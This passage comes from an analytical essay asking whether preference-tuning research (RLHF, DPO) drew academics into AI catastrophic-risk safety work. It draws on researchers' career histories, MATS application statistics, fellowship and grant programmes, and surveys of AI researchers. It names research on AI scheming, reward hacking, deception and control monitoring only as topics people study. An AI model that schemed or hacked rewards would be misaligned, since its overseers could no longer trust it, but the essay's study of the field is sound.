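But Korbak did some of his preference research with people who were already worried about AI. He worked with Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman at FAR AI and as a visitor at New York University. Perez became interested in AI safety as an undergraduate, after reading the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and then Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. This account comes from 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*, and the organisation has an interest in crediting its own advice, but the order of events is clear enough. Bowman had led the 2022 study of sandwiching. Korbak's colleagues may have interested him in catastrophic risk, or he may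 have cared about it before he met them. His job history fits either possibility as well as it fits the view that preference research led him to the subject.

After a master's degree at ETH Zurich, Jérémy Scheurer also worked with Perez at FAR AI, on aligning language models to human preferences (MATS, *Jérémy Scheurer*). By the time the survey came out in July 2023, he was at Apollo Research, which advises governments on threats from loss of control and still lists him among its technical staff. He moved when academics had barely begun to rush into preference tuning. His work on preferences could still have persuaded him to study catastrophic risk, but he did it at a safety organisation.

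A publication list can be misleading on its own. For example, anyone who compared the dates of David Lindner's first paper on feedback and his first on scheming would count him as a success for the gateway view. The publication index dblp lists his 2023 doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich as *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In November 2024 he and his co-authors published a paper on how to argue that an AI system isn't scheming, and in December he published tests of whether models can reason about themselves and change their own set-up to reach a goal. He now works on scheming in Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team, according to MATS's *David Lindner*.

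A statement he wrote while still at ETH Zurich makes this less convincing. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Lindner*, he explained that he cared about existential safety because he thought there was "a non-negligible chance" that very capable AI systems would pose an existential risk in the coming decades, and that research done now could reduce it. He said most of his work at the time was on reward learning, specifically on learning more from less data. He already saw his feedback research as a way to work on catastrophic risk, and the scheming papers continued the same interest.

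The statement has no date, so Lindner may have become interested in reward learning before he became concerned about the danger. He was also answering a question about why he cares about existential safety, which gave him some reason to sound concerned. Still, he was working on making human feedback more efficient for safety reasons. In a 2022 forum reply, Cotra had advised safety researchers against spending much more time on that work.

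Lindner's case also suggests a more modest version of the gateway view. Preference research may not have made him worry about catastrophic risk, but it probably helped make him employable on a safety team. His recent work includes MONA, a method for reducing reward hacking in which a model takes several steps to get a reward it shouldn't have, and a doctorate on how agents learn from rewards is good preparation for that work. If other people were already worried but lacked the skills for safety work, tuning models could have helped them get in. Comparing their beliefs before and after would miss this.

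Marcus Williams, who led the experiment on training chatbots with users' approval, wasn't one of the 32, but his path is similar. Before that project he did independent research on preference modelling and reinforcement learning, and he now monitors AI systems at OpenAI for deception and scheming. MATS's *Marcus Williams* calls his early research independent *alignment* research. Depending on what he meant by "alignment", he was either already interested in safety then or became interested later.

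### People who were already in safety

Five of the nine people on safety teams had visible ties to safety before they joined, and those ties didn't come from tuning language models.

Sam Marks took part in MATS in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, according to MATS's *Sam Marks*. He then did postdoctoral research on interpretability and now leads a team at Anthropic that works on honesty, oversight and auditing models for misalignment. He may have written about RLHF, but it didn't lead him into AI safety research.

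Davies founded and led the Harvard AI Safety Team while studying computer science there, according to MATS's *Xander Davies*. The survey's acknowledgements include that group, so he was leading a safety organisation by the time he was leading the survey. He now runs the UK AI Security Institute's red-teaming group, which attacks the safeguards on advanced models to find weaknesses.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie already called himself an alignment researcher when he wrote the forum post that became part of the survey. According to his own site, *Charbel-Raphaël Segerie*, he is executive director of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, and has taught a master's course and organised training camps on the subject. He thought RLHF distracted people from the main problem, so it is unlikely to have led him into AI safety.

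Micah Carroll has the longest record of these researchers. In 2022, according to Wonderfest's *Micah Carroll*, he was a second-year doctoral student at Berkeley and a former intern at its Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He was already measuring how recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning manipulate what users want. In October 2024, he still introduced himself as a Berkeley student when he presented the experiment on users' approval in his talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*. He is now on leave from Berkeley and works on OpenAI's safety team. MATS's *Micah Carroll* lists his interests as deception, scalable oversight and ways of monitoring models. He studied manipulation in recommender systems before he studied it in chatbots, so RLHF gave him a new example of a problem he was already working on.

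Anca Dragan, one of Carroll's advisers, directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and is an associate professor at Berkeley. Her work with Hadfield-Menell on machines that assist people began several years before ChatGPT came out.

These histories overlap. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper listed on Freedman's site, compared two ways for a machine to learn what a person wants. Four of the survey's 32 authors (Freedman, Dragan, Pedro Freire and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov) had worked on it three years before the survey, with the head of a safety centre among their colleagues. Freedman had been a researcher at CHAI since 2019. The 32 should not all be treated as independent examples of people whom RLHF affected, because some had recruited, taught or worked with others.

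Javier Rando, the ninth person on a safety team, doesn't clearly fit any view. He studied security and machine learning at ETH Zurich, spent the summer of 2024 on a safety team at Meta, and by his own account on *Javier Rando* now looks for new threats to language models at Anthropic. As a doctoral student he told the Future of Life Institute, in *Javier Rando*, that people might gradually lose power by relying too heavily on AI. This is a catastrophic risk in a broad sense, but he doesn't say in either account whether preference tuning had anything to do with his concern.

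### Leaving safety work for a product company

Andi Peng's career doesn't fit any of the three views well. As a doctoral student at MIT, she studied preference models for robots and other agents. In December 2022, according to her own list of news, she helped organise a workshop on aligning robots' representations of the world with people's. In February 2023, five months before the survey, she won a fellowship from the safety funder Open Philanthropy. She later led Anthropic's safety evaluations for national security, according to MATS's *Andi Peng*. Up to that point she could be seen as a gateway case, although the fellowship linked her to the safety community before the survey.

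She then left to help found Humans&, a company that plans to make software for people to work together, something like a messaging app with AI assistance. In an interview with *The New York Times*, retold by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Un start-up de inteligență artificială, evaluat la miliarde de dolari*, Peng said that Anthropic trained its model to work by itself and liked to point out that it could run for 8, 24 or 50 hours on one task. She saw people and machines as complementary and had never wanted to build systems that replaced workers. The same article says her old team tried to stop Anthropic's models from lying or harming users' mental health. This differs from national security work, so her work there may have changed.

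Peng is now at a company that will sell a commercial product, which fits the diversion view's prediction that preference researchers will end up improving such products. But she left safety work, and she said she did so because she was worried about what AI does to jobs. The money may have made leaving easier. Humans& had raised $480 million and investors valued it at $4.48 billion when it was three months old and had about 20 employees. We can't tell from an interview how much that mattered.

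Thomas Krendl Gilbert, the other person in the company row, fits the diversion view even less. According to New America's *Thomas Krendl Gilbert*, his company, Hortus AI, aims to help local communities use AI on their own terms. He has a doctorate in machine ethics and epistemology from Berkeley. The rule puts him in the same row as someone who tunes a chatbot to win more votes, but his interests are closer to AI ethics than to product tuning or catastrophic risk.

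None of the 17 clearly moved straight from preference research to training commercial models. People who did would probably be easier to find among researchers who wrote papers on better tuning, none of whom are in the count.

### Job titles and the work behind them

Casper is the clearest example of what the rule gets wrong. He counts under university because he is now an assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, but his whole career has been in safety. He worked at CHAI before his doctorate, and SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, lists a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute and a research residency at the UK's AI safety institute. He has also written for the *International AI Safety Report*. He says he has never worked for a big technology company and never will, so a rule that looked only for jobs at AI companies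 would have missed him.

Liron Shapira, who interviewed Casper in 2026, describes him as relatively unworried that a rogue superintelligence will drive humanity extinct. Casper worries more that a handful of companies will control extremely powerful AI and leave the public weaker, and he favours taxes and regulation to restrain them. He also said he would prefer less research on AI alignment. The survey's lead author has therefore spent years among people who study catastrophic risk without sharing their main fear, which a count of posts held would not show.

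Sorting by employer also doesn't show what the other university researchers study. Krueger works on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction, so he is a catastrophic-risk researcher, but the rule groups him with people who study something else. Dylan Hadfield-Menell runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, and his site, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, lists learning from human feedback, studying the insides of AI systems and designing institutions to oversee them. Christoffersen, Freedman and Shi all describe an interest in aligning AI, and Shi was working on getting language models to give truthful answers. A count by subject would put 15 of the 17 in safety or alignment, all except Gilbert and Peng. But this wide sense of alignment includes ordinary preference tuning, so a count by subject is no better than the count by employer for measuring how many study catastrophic risk.

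The safety row combines different kinds of work. Lindner, Carroll, Korbak and Marks describe work on deception, scheming, monitoring or auditing, which is close to the narrow definition of catastrophic-risk research. Davies and Rando work mostly on attacks and misuse, some of which could be catastrophic and some of which would only embarrass a company. Moving Dragan to the university row because of her professorship would lower the total from nine to eight, and adding Freedman because of CHAI would raise it to ten, but the row would still mix these kinds of work.

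A team's name reveals little about the purpose of its work, as Korbak's time at Anthropic shows. He worked on honesty post-training, and post-training is the stage of development that includes RLHF. An assistant that admits what it doesn't know is more useful to customers and easier for its overseers to trust. At another company, a product team might have done the same work, and the rule would then have counted him under other company work.

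## Safety workshops, fellowships and grants

Many newcomers to AI safety take part in a workshop, fellowship or funded project before getting a job in the field. If the gateway view is right, a sizeable share of them should have worked on preference tuning first. Organisers could check this, because they usually ask applicants about their background. But MATS, for example, groups its applicants by academic degree rather than by what they studied, and the other programmes mostly report how many applicants and places they had.

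### Workshops and their host conferences

A conference workshop is usually a day of talks and short papers on one subject, so taking part requires much less commitment from a newcomer than changing jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* lists workshops alongside competitions, fellowships and social events, and describes lowering barriers to entry as one of their purposes.

The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS took place in December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out. Contributors must have written their papers earlier, when few academics were working on RLHF, so they had some other reason for their interest in safety. A year later NeurIPS hosted SoLaR, a workshop on socially responsible language modelling, and in December 2024 it hosted one on safe generative AI. Both titles could cover papers on bias or privacy, so taking part in either workshop doesn't show that someone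 was studying catastrophic risk.

The event closest to preference alignment was a workshop at ICML in July 2024 on models of human feedback. People who tune chatbots could plausibly have picked up concerns about losing control of AI there, since people with those concerns also have reasons to attend. However, someone can present a better reward model at such a workshop and then continue the same line of work. FAR AI, a safety organisation, runs the Alignment Workshops, so professors who attend them probably hear the arguments about catastrophic risk. But they may have accepted the invitation because they already thought those arguments were worth hearing.

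Growth in a workshop's submissions would mean little unless it outpaced the growth of machine learning as a whole. The ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's count accepted almost twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2023, so a workshop that received 100 submissions in 2023 would have needed about 188 in 2025 to keep pace. Safety papers also became much more common at the main conferences over the same period. A paper that would once have gone to a safety workshop could now get into the main programme, so a workshop might shrink even while research on its subject grew.

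The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had a separate track for alignment in 2025 and 2026. A separate track can increase the number of papers called "alignment" without attracting new researchers, because some researchers will choose it over the general track for work they would have done anyway. Some of that work will be on DPO, since DPO papers already use the word.

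### Applications to MATS

Each MATS cohort places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors for 12 weeks of full-time research. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned MATS analysis for planning later cohorts, gives the number of completed applications and the applicants' level of education.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Applicants at doctoral level |
|---|---|---|
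| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 20% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 24% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 27% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | 28% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 8% (level missing for about a quarter of applicants) |

MATS received 2,062 applications for the first two cohorts and 2,750 for the next two, a rise of 33%. The number of papers at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences rose by 39% from 2024 to 2025. Applications to MATS were therefore growing at about the same rate as machine-learning research in general, as one would expect if neither RLHF nor anything else was making researchers more likely to apply. For summer 2026, however, applications were 52% higher than for the previous summer.

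About 26% of the 2026 applicants had applied to an earlier cohort, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* The other 1,633 were first-time applicants, more than the total number of applicants the previous summer, so repeat applications can't explain all of the rise. MATS had also changed its application process, which may have made it easier for some people to enter. Before 2026 each mentor's group, or stream, reviewed its own applicants, but now everyone goes through a central review first and chooses mentors only at the last stage.

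The written conclusions describe a slow shift towards applicants with fewer qualifications, but the education table shows the doctoral share rising from 20% to 28% and the bachelor's share falling from 44% to 35% between summer 2024 and winter 2025–26. The doctoral share's apparent fall to 8% in 2026 probably reflects missing data, because the shares for that cohort add up to only 75%. If all the missing people had doctorates, the true figure would be 33%.

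The number of applicants with research training seems to have increased through early 2026. The summer 2024 cohort had about 240 applicants at doctoral level (20% of 1,184), and the winter 2025–26 cohort had about 360. The gateway view is about these people. But a doctorate could be in physics, philosophy or reinforcement learning, and every cohort in the table applied after the DPO paper came out, so there is no earlier cohort for comparison.

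### What MATS selects for

In its 2026 selection process, MATS first used a language model to screen out applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the rest, and about 600 went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers, or roughly one for every 18 applicants.

For experimental work, which MATS calls its empirical track, the score in the second stage was:

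score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied the research part of an applicant's score by 1 if their experience matched the chosen streams directly, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant who would otherwise get 3 for everything scores 3.0 with directly relevant experience and 2.4 with distant experience (0.9 + 1.05 + 0.45). That difference of 0.6 is bigger than the average gap between returning and first-time applicants, which was 0.42.

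OpenAI employees who mentor at MATS offer projects on scalable oversight, reward hacking and character training, according to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*. A student who has trained reward models would probably earn a higher multiplier for a reward-hacking project than one who has only studied image recognition, and so have a better chance of getting in, even if both were equally worried about AI. As in David Lindner's case, preference research may make people easier to recruit without being the reason they want to join.

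Mentors also ranked a larger share of returning applicants (15.2%) than of first-time applicants (6.2%). Most of this gap arose in the early stages, according to the analysis, but among people who reached the last stage of the empirical track, mentors still ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-time applicants. Of the 188 people that mentors ranked in 2026, 86 had applied before, so nearly half had already wanted to work on safety when they applied to an earlier cohort.

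### What MATS alumni went on to do

MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, though MATS later heard from two more who did. Two of these three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, and one of those two described the job as both alignment and pretraining.

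The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, and people who had stayed in the field may have been more willing to answer. The true share working on alignment would be about 36% if none of the other alumni did, and about 90% if all of them did. Even 36% would be high for a programme that takes people with little experience. The survey suggests that people who reach a safety fellowship seldom move into improving commercial products. The diversion view is about an earlier choice, when a student decides between a paper on chat quality and one on risk.

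The survey gives little evidence about whether RLHF influenced who came. At least the first two programmes began before ChatGPT's release, and MATS reported respondents' highest degrees (40% bachelor's, 40% master's, 20% doctorates) but not their earlier subjects. One person wrote that MATS had been the most significant event of their life apart from reading "the sequences", a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which suggests that they reached the safety community through its own literature. Another had been applying for safety jobs for years. A third probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure that the change was for the better. No respondent credits RLHF or DPO in the comments MATS chose to print.

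A few comments describe people bringing ideas from the safety community into universities. One former fellow had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. Another had interested more people at their university in alignment, and their adviser was about to teach a course on safety. An academic who first learned about safety in that course would have come to it through a MATS alumnus, even if the course began with RLHF.

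*Do application features predict post-program publications?* covers 199 fellows from later MATS cohorts, which ran between the winter of 2023–24 and the winter of 2024–25, including extensions. Of these, 146 (73%) had since published at least one paper. Only 12 of the 87 fellows in the winter 2025–26 cohort had published, but they had had only about six months to do so. The analysis also tested whether application data could predict who would publish. The AUC, which is the chance that the prediction ranks a fellow who published above one who didn't, was between 0.72 and 0.78, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This overstates the prediction's accuracy because it was tested on the same fellows used to build it. For the two latest cohorts, the best single predictor was the applicant's earlier publication record. Some of the research credited to MATS therefore comes from people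 who were already publishing, although their earlier papers may have been on any subject.

### Fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic began its Fellows Program as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now lasts four months and has expanded beyond safety. According to Business Today, the tracks are AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Fellows in the United States receive $3,850 a week, and each has about $15,000 a month to spend on computing. The safety track covers scalable oversight, adversarial robustness, the inner workings of models and the welfare of AI systems. Its possible mentors include Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez, who worked on the early studies of sycophancy and oversight.

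Getting in is harder than at MATS. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, repeats a forum post's estimate that Anthropic accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, which would be a little over 30 people. The same source puts acceptance rates at most selective full-time programmes between 3% and 10%. Part-time programmes are easier to enter. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* gives an acceptance rate of about 20% in autumn 2025 for SPAR, a programme for mentored safety projects.

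Anthropic reported that over 35% of earlier fellows had joined the company to work full-time on safety. In its advertisement for security fellows, the company says that over 40% received a full-time offer, and Business Today gives a range of 25% to 50% across cohorts. These figures are compatible because some fellows turn down offers and cohorts differ. More than 80% of fellows produced a paper or another public result.

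The programme is a poor test of the gateway view for two reasons. Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate, earlier machine-learning work or publications, and it has taken people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity, so fellows needn't have published on preferences. In its advertisement, Anthropic also asks for people who are already "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". If applicants meet that criterion, their concern predates the fellowship, though anyone who wants the job has a reason to profess it.

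The reinforcement-learning track is for engineers who want to train, test and debug large models. It would suit an academic who had spent two years on preference tuning, and could lead to work on Anthropic's products. Anyone who counted Anthropic fellows without separating the tracks would count this person as a recruit to safety.

OpenAI's newer programme is also broad. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) gives the terms of the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI. They can work remotely or at Constellation, a non-profit research centre in Berkeley, and each must produce substantial work, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

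The OpenAI fellowship's subjects include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, oversight of AI agents and severe forms of misuse. Only the last two are clearly close to catastrophic risk. OpenAI invited people from social science, cybersecurity and human-computer interaction as well as computer science, and asked for no particular qualification. Fellows get credits to use OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. Someone who wants to study what preference training does to a model will therefore find it easier to work with public models, as university researchers already do.

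### Grants for people new to alignment

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, made the clearest attempt to use RLHF's weaknesses to recruit researchers. In December 2023, OpenAI partnered with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, to offer $10 million for research on controlling such systems, through a program called *Superalignment Fast Grants*. University laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs.

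Like Christiano, OpenAI started from the problem that RLHF works poorly when people can't judge the results, such as a million lines of complicated code written by a superhuman model. The company asked for work on weak-to-strong generalization, which its researchers had just introduced, and on scalable oversight, interpretability, honesty and other subjects. It required no experience in alignment and was looking for people who wanted to work on it "for the first time".

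An academic who already knew RLHF could follow this argument easily and would now be paid to act on it, so the grants are a likely place to find people who moved from preference tuning to research on catastrophic risk. However, the money could also have persuaded them to move. The smallest grant was $100,000, so the fund could support at most 100 projects, and far fewer if the average was near $500,000. The announcement came before anyone had applied, so it shows whom OpenAI hoped to attract rather than whom it chose. Showing that RLHF led the winners to this research would require a list of them and their publications from before December 2023.

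OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, but research on the team's subjects continued. Leike, who had worked on the grants announcement, later endorsed Anthropic's fellowship in a similar spirit. OpenAI's mentors at MATS still list scalable oversight among their main areas. OpenAI also contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that the UK AI Security Institute set up with several partners.

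The Alignment Project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. That averages fewer than two per institution, which suggests that interest now reaches well beyond the few centres that studied AI risk before ChatGPT. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and announced 60 grants, about 7% of the applications. The wide spread of applications is the best sign from these programmes that academics in general have become willing to work on alignment, although it doesn't show why they applied.

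The institute's staff helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their theory of change, meaning their account of how the research would reduce risk. A final proposal may therefore explain the project's connection to catastrophic risk better than its author would have done alone. Ren and colleagues suspected that researchers describe ordinary work as safety research to please funders. Here the funder helped with the description, probably for good reasons, so it would be hard to tell whether a winner had changed direction or had learned to explain the same project differently.

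### The projects on offer

Fellowships also show which subjects mentors want newcomers to work on. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had listed publicly and tagged each one with its research themes. Garg, who had been applying for short research jobs in AI safety, saw each project as a mentor's bet on what the next researchers should learn. His results begin with mechanistic interpretability.

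MATS reported that interpretability had also featured in 52% of fellows' presentations almost three years earlier, in its winter 2023–24 cohort. That was soon after the DPO paper, when preference tuning was spreading quickly through universities. Interpretability was also the largest topic in Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers.

Programmes differ in the subjects they name, but some patterns are clear.

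| Programme | Subjects it names |
|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | Weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability, scalable oversight, honesty, whether a model's stated reasoning is its real reasoning, adversarial robustness, tests |
| Anthropic Fellows, safety track, 2026 | Scalable oversight, adversarial robustness, mechanistic interpretability, AI welfare |
| OpenAI mentors at MATS | Scalable oversight, AI control, monitoring and interpretability, adversarial robustness, security; also reward hacking, character training and several narrower subjects |
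| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026–27 | Safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy, oversight of agents, severe misuse |

Scalable oversight appears in three of the four rows, and the fourth includes oversight of agents. No row includes ordinary preference tuning, meaning training a model to give more popular answers. Character training and honesty come closest. The lists aren't complete, and a mentor could supervise a project that uses DPO, but nobody seems to advertise improving DPO as the goal.

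This is some evidence against the strongest form of the diversion view, because the people who run these programmes don't count chat quality as safety work, even if conference authors do. It also means that an academic who comes from preference tuning usually has to change subject to get a place. For example, a student who has spent a year on reward models and wants to join the OpenAI mentors at MATS would have to propose something like a test of reward hacking. The gateway view predicts this move, but we can't tell from the lists how many people make it.

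The 137 projects on SPAR's spring 2026 list are hard to count by theme. Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of Berkeley, for example, proposed to detect signs of deception and power-seeking inside a model. SPAR files their project under alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, so adding up the tags would count it three times, and the shares of all the themes would total more than 100%. Another project, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, could help to prevent a biological attack but has nothing to do with training models. The "alignment" tag also doesn't separate projects on deception from projects on preferences, so even a careful total for that tag wouldn't answer the question about RLHF.

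### Money, mentors and alarm

Several things besides preference tuning could have increased the number of people coming into safety programmes.

Money is the most obvious reason a doctoral student who isn't worried about extinction might join a safety fellowship. Anthropic's weekly stipend works out at about $200,000 a year. MATS pays $1,250 a week, about $65,000 a year, and Constellation's Astra Fellowship pays $8,400 a month, about $100,000 a year. Still, 30% of the MATS alumni who answered the survey said they would have taken part without the stipend, which was then $4,800 a month. They may have been exceptionally committed, since they joined when the field was smaller and had fewer jobs.

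MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 places, so it can't take many more fellows without finding more supervisors, however many people apply. Growth in the number of fellows therefore reflects the supply of experienced researchers and funding at least as much as demand. The number of applications is a better measure of interest than the number of places, which better reflects how many people the field can absorb. Alumni valued the people most, with 82% rating their peers as the best part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% saying the same of mentorship. If colleagues change a fellow's mind during the program, that change has little to do with earlier work on reward models.

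Alarm about AI's progress could also have led people to these programmes. MATS applications rose most in 2026, three years after DPO and after several generations of more capable models. Preference tuning could have had a delayed effect, since a student who began a doctorate in 2023 might be looking for a first job in 2026. But the same new models could have alarmed people who had never tuned one, as the common-cause view predicts.

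Even a direct count of applicants from preference research would need a comparison with similar researchers. If 300 of 1,000 applicants had published on RLHF or DPO, that would mean little if 30% of all language-model researchers had done so too. If only 10% had, these researchers would have applied at nearly four times the rate of the others, and the gateway view would have its first solid numerical support. A programme would have to find out four things to settle it:

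- the subjects of each applicant's papers before they applied, with dates;
- when the applicant first became concerned about catastrophic risk, and why;
- the same facts about people it rejected, since selection favours relevant experience;
- how many similar researchers worked on preferences and never applied.

MATS already collects some of the relevant data. Applicants describe their background, experience and motivation on its first-stage form, and MATS rates how closely their experience matches the work. A breakdown of the 2,210 applications from 2026 by earlier research topic would show how many applicants had worked on RLHF or DPO. The statements of motivation would help show whether they were worried about catastrophic risk before that work, although applicants have good reason to say they have long been worried.

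## What researchers say changed their minds

Job histories and fellowship applications don't show why people did what they did, so it makes sense to ask them. But people who survey AI researchers mostly ask how likely a catastrophe is and how soon AI will match human ability, and hardly ever ask what led someone to an answer. RLHF and DPO could therefore have changed many minds without anyone recording it.

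### Worry before and after ChatGPT

In May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* About 480 people replied, and those in the target group made up roughly 5% of it. They split almost evenly over the importance of AGI, and 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Most academics hadn't yet worked with human feedback, so most of those who agreed must have reached that view some other way.

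AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The respondent counts below come from its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the forecasts come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| Survey | Respondents | Year by which they saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people |
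|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 (published September 2026) | 1,580 | 2042 |

The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The forecast years depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2024, AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, and the answer was 2098.

AI Impacts also asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that it wrote to 18,459 working addresses in October 2023 and 15% replied. It randomly assigned people different versions of the question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered the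 general version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. In December 2024 AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied. Portfolio gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question.

These two sets of answers help separate the common-cause view from the gateway view. A researcher who has watched a reward model fail has a reason to raise their estimate of the danger, but little reason to expect human-level AI sooner. A researcher surprised by GPT-4 has a reason to do both. By October 2023 the expected date of human-level AI had moved 12 years earlier, while the median risk was still 5%. The median risk can't have risen since 2022, because AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that it had been at least 5% in every round. So researchers' expectations about the speed of AI progress changed first, which is consistent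 with new models having surprised them.

The median risk estimate doubled over the next 14 months, while many academics were taking up DPO. The gateway view could still be partly right, but the doubling is weaker evidence for it than it appears. People tend to give round numbers like 5% or 10%, so a few different answers near the middle can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

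A researcher's estimate of AI risk is also poor evidence that they have changed their mind. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and only 10.3% chose the top answer, that the subject was a particular interest of theirs. Those who had thought about it a little or very little gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%. Many respondents evidently gave a figure on the spot, so an estimate could be anything from a considered judgement to a guess.

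### Whether worried people answer more often

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results overstate how worried researchers are overall. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If the true share among everyone invited were 30%, then at a 10% response rate, about 17% of the worried researchers and 7% of the others would have had to reply to produce that figure.

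That is a large difference, and AI Impacts took steps to prevent it. Its 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey. AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but thinks there are too few of them to affect the results much. This is a good reply to the claim that activists produced the results, but it doesn't help test the gateway view, which is about a small group that the survey could easily over- or under-represent.

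Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The answers gave little support to the idea that the field is fixated on existential threats. AI Impacts, which runs a rival survey and so has an interest in the comparison, reports that only 4% of the people invited replied. The results of the two surveys could both be right, because someone can believe that AI has a 10% chance of ending human control and spend more time worrying about misinformation, which is already happening.

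An open-ended question is also a better test of RLHF's influence, because researchers can answer with whatever is on their minds. If preference tuning had made loss of control a pressing worry for many academics, they should have mentioned it often.

### From worry to a change of topic

Worrying about AI risk doesn't necessarily change what a researcher works on. The best evidence comes from early 2022, when Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and gave them the standard arguments about the dangers of advanced AI. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Of the 97, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

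Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. "Something new at work" could include reading a paper or talking to a colleague, so at most 15% changed research topic because of the interview, and possibly none did.

Gates also discussed with 55 of the researchers whether they would work on alignment themselves, and 13 were potentially interested. That share probably overstates interest in the whole group, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had already rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive. Among those who weren't interested, some had other priorities and some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems.

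These answers are the best support for the gateway view in the interviews and surveys, although nobody mentioned RLHF as a reason. Before ChatGPT, researchers said they lacked a concrete problem and a visible example, and Christiano had hoped that RLHF would supply both. A university student in 2024 could download a public model, watch its answers get worse as its reward rose, and write a paper about it. But the objections researchers give in interviews may not be what keeps them from studying catastrophic risk. Someone who asks for a concrete problem may get one and still prefer their old subject, and the university papers on overoptimization mostly treated it as a technical problem.

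By 2025 the word "alignment" had spread much further than the ideas behind it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and got 111 replies, a rate of 10%. About two thirds of the respondents were academics. Field asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety:

| Idea | Academics who had never heard of it or had only heard the name |
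|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence (AI systems with different goals tending to seek the same things, such as staying switched on) | 70% |

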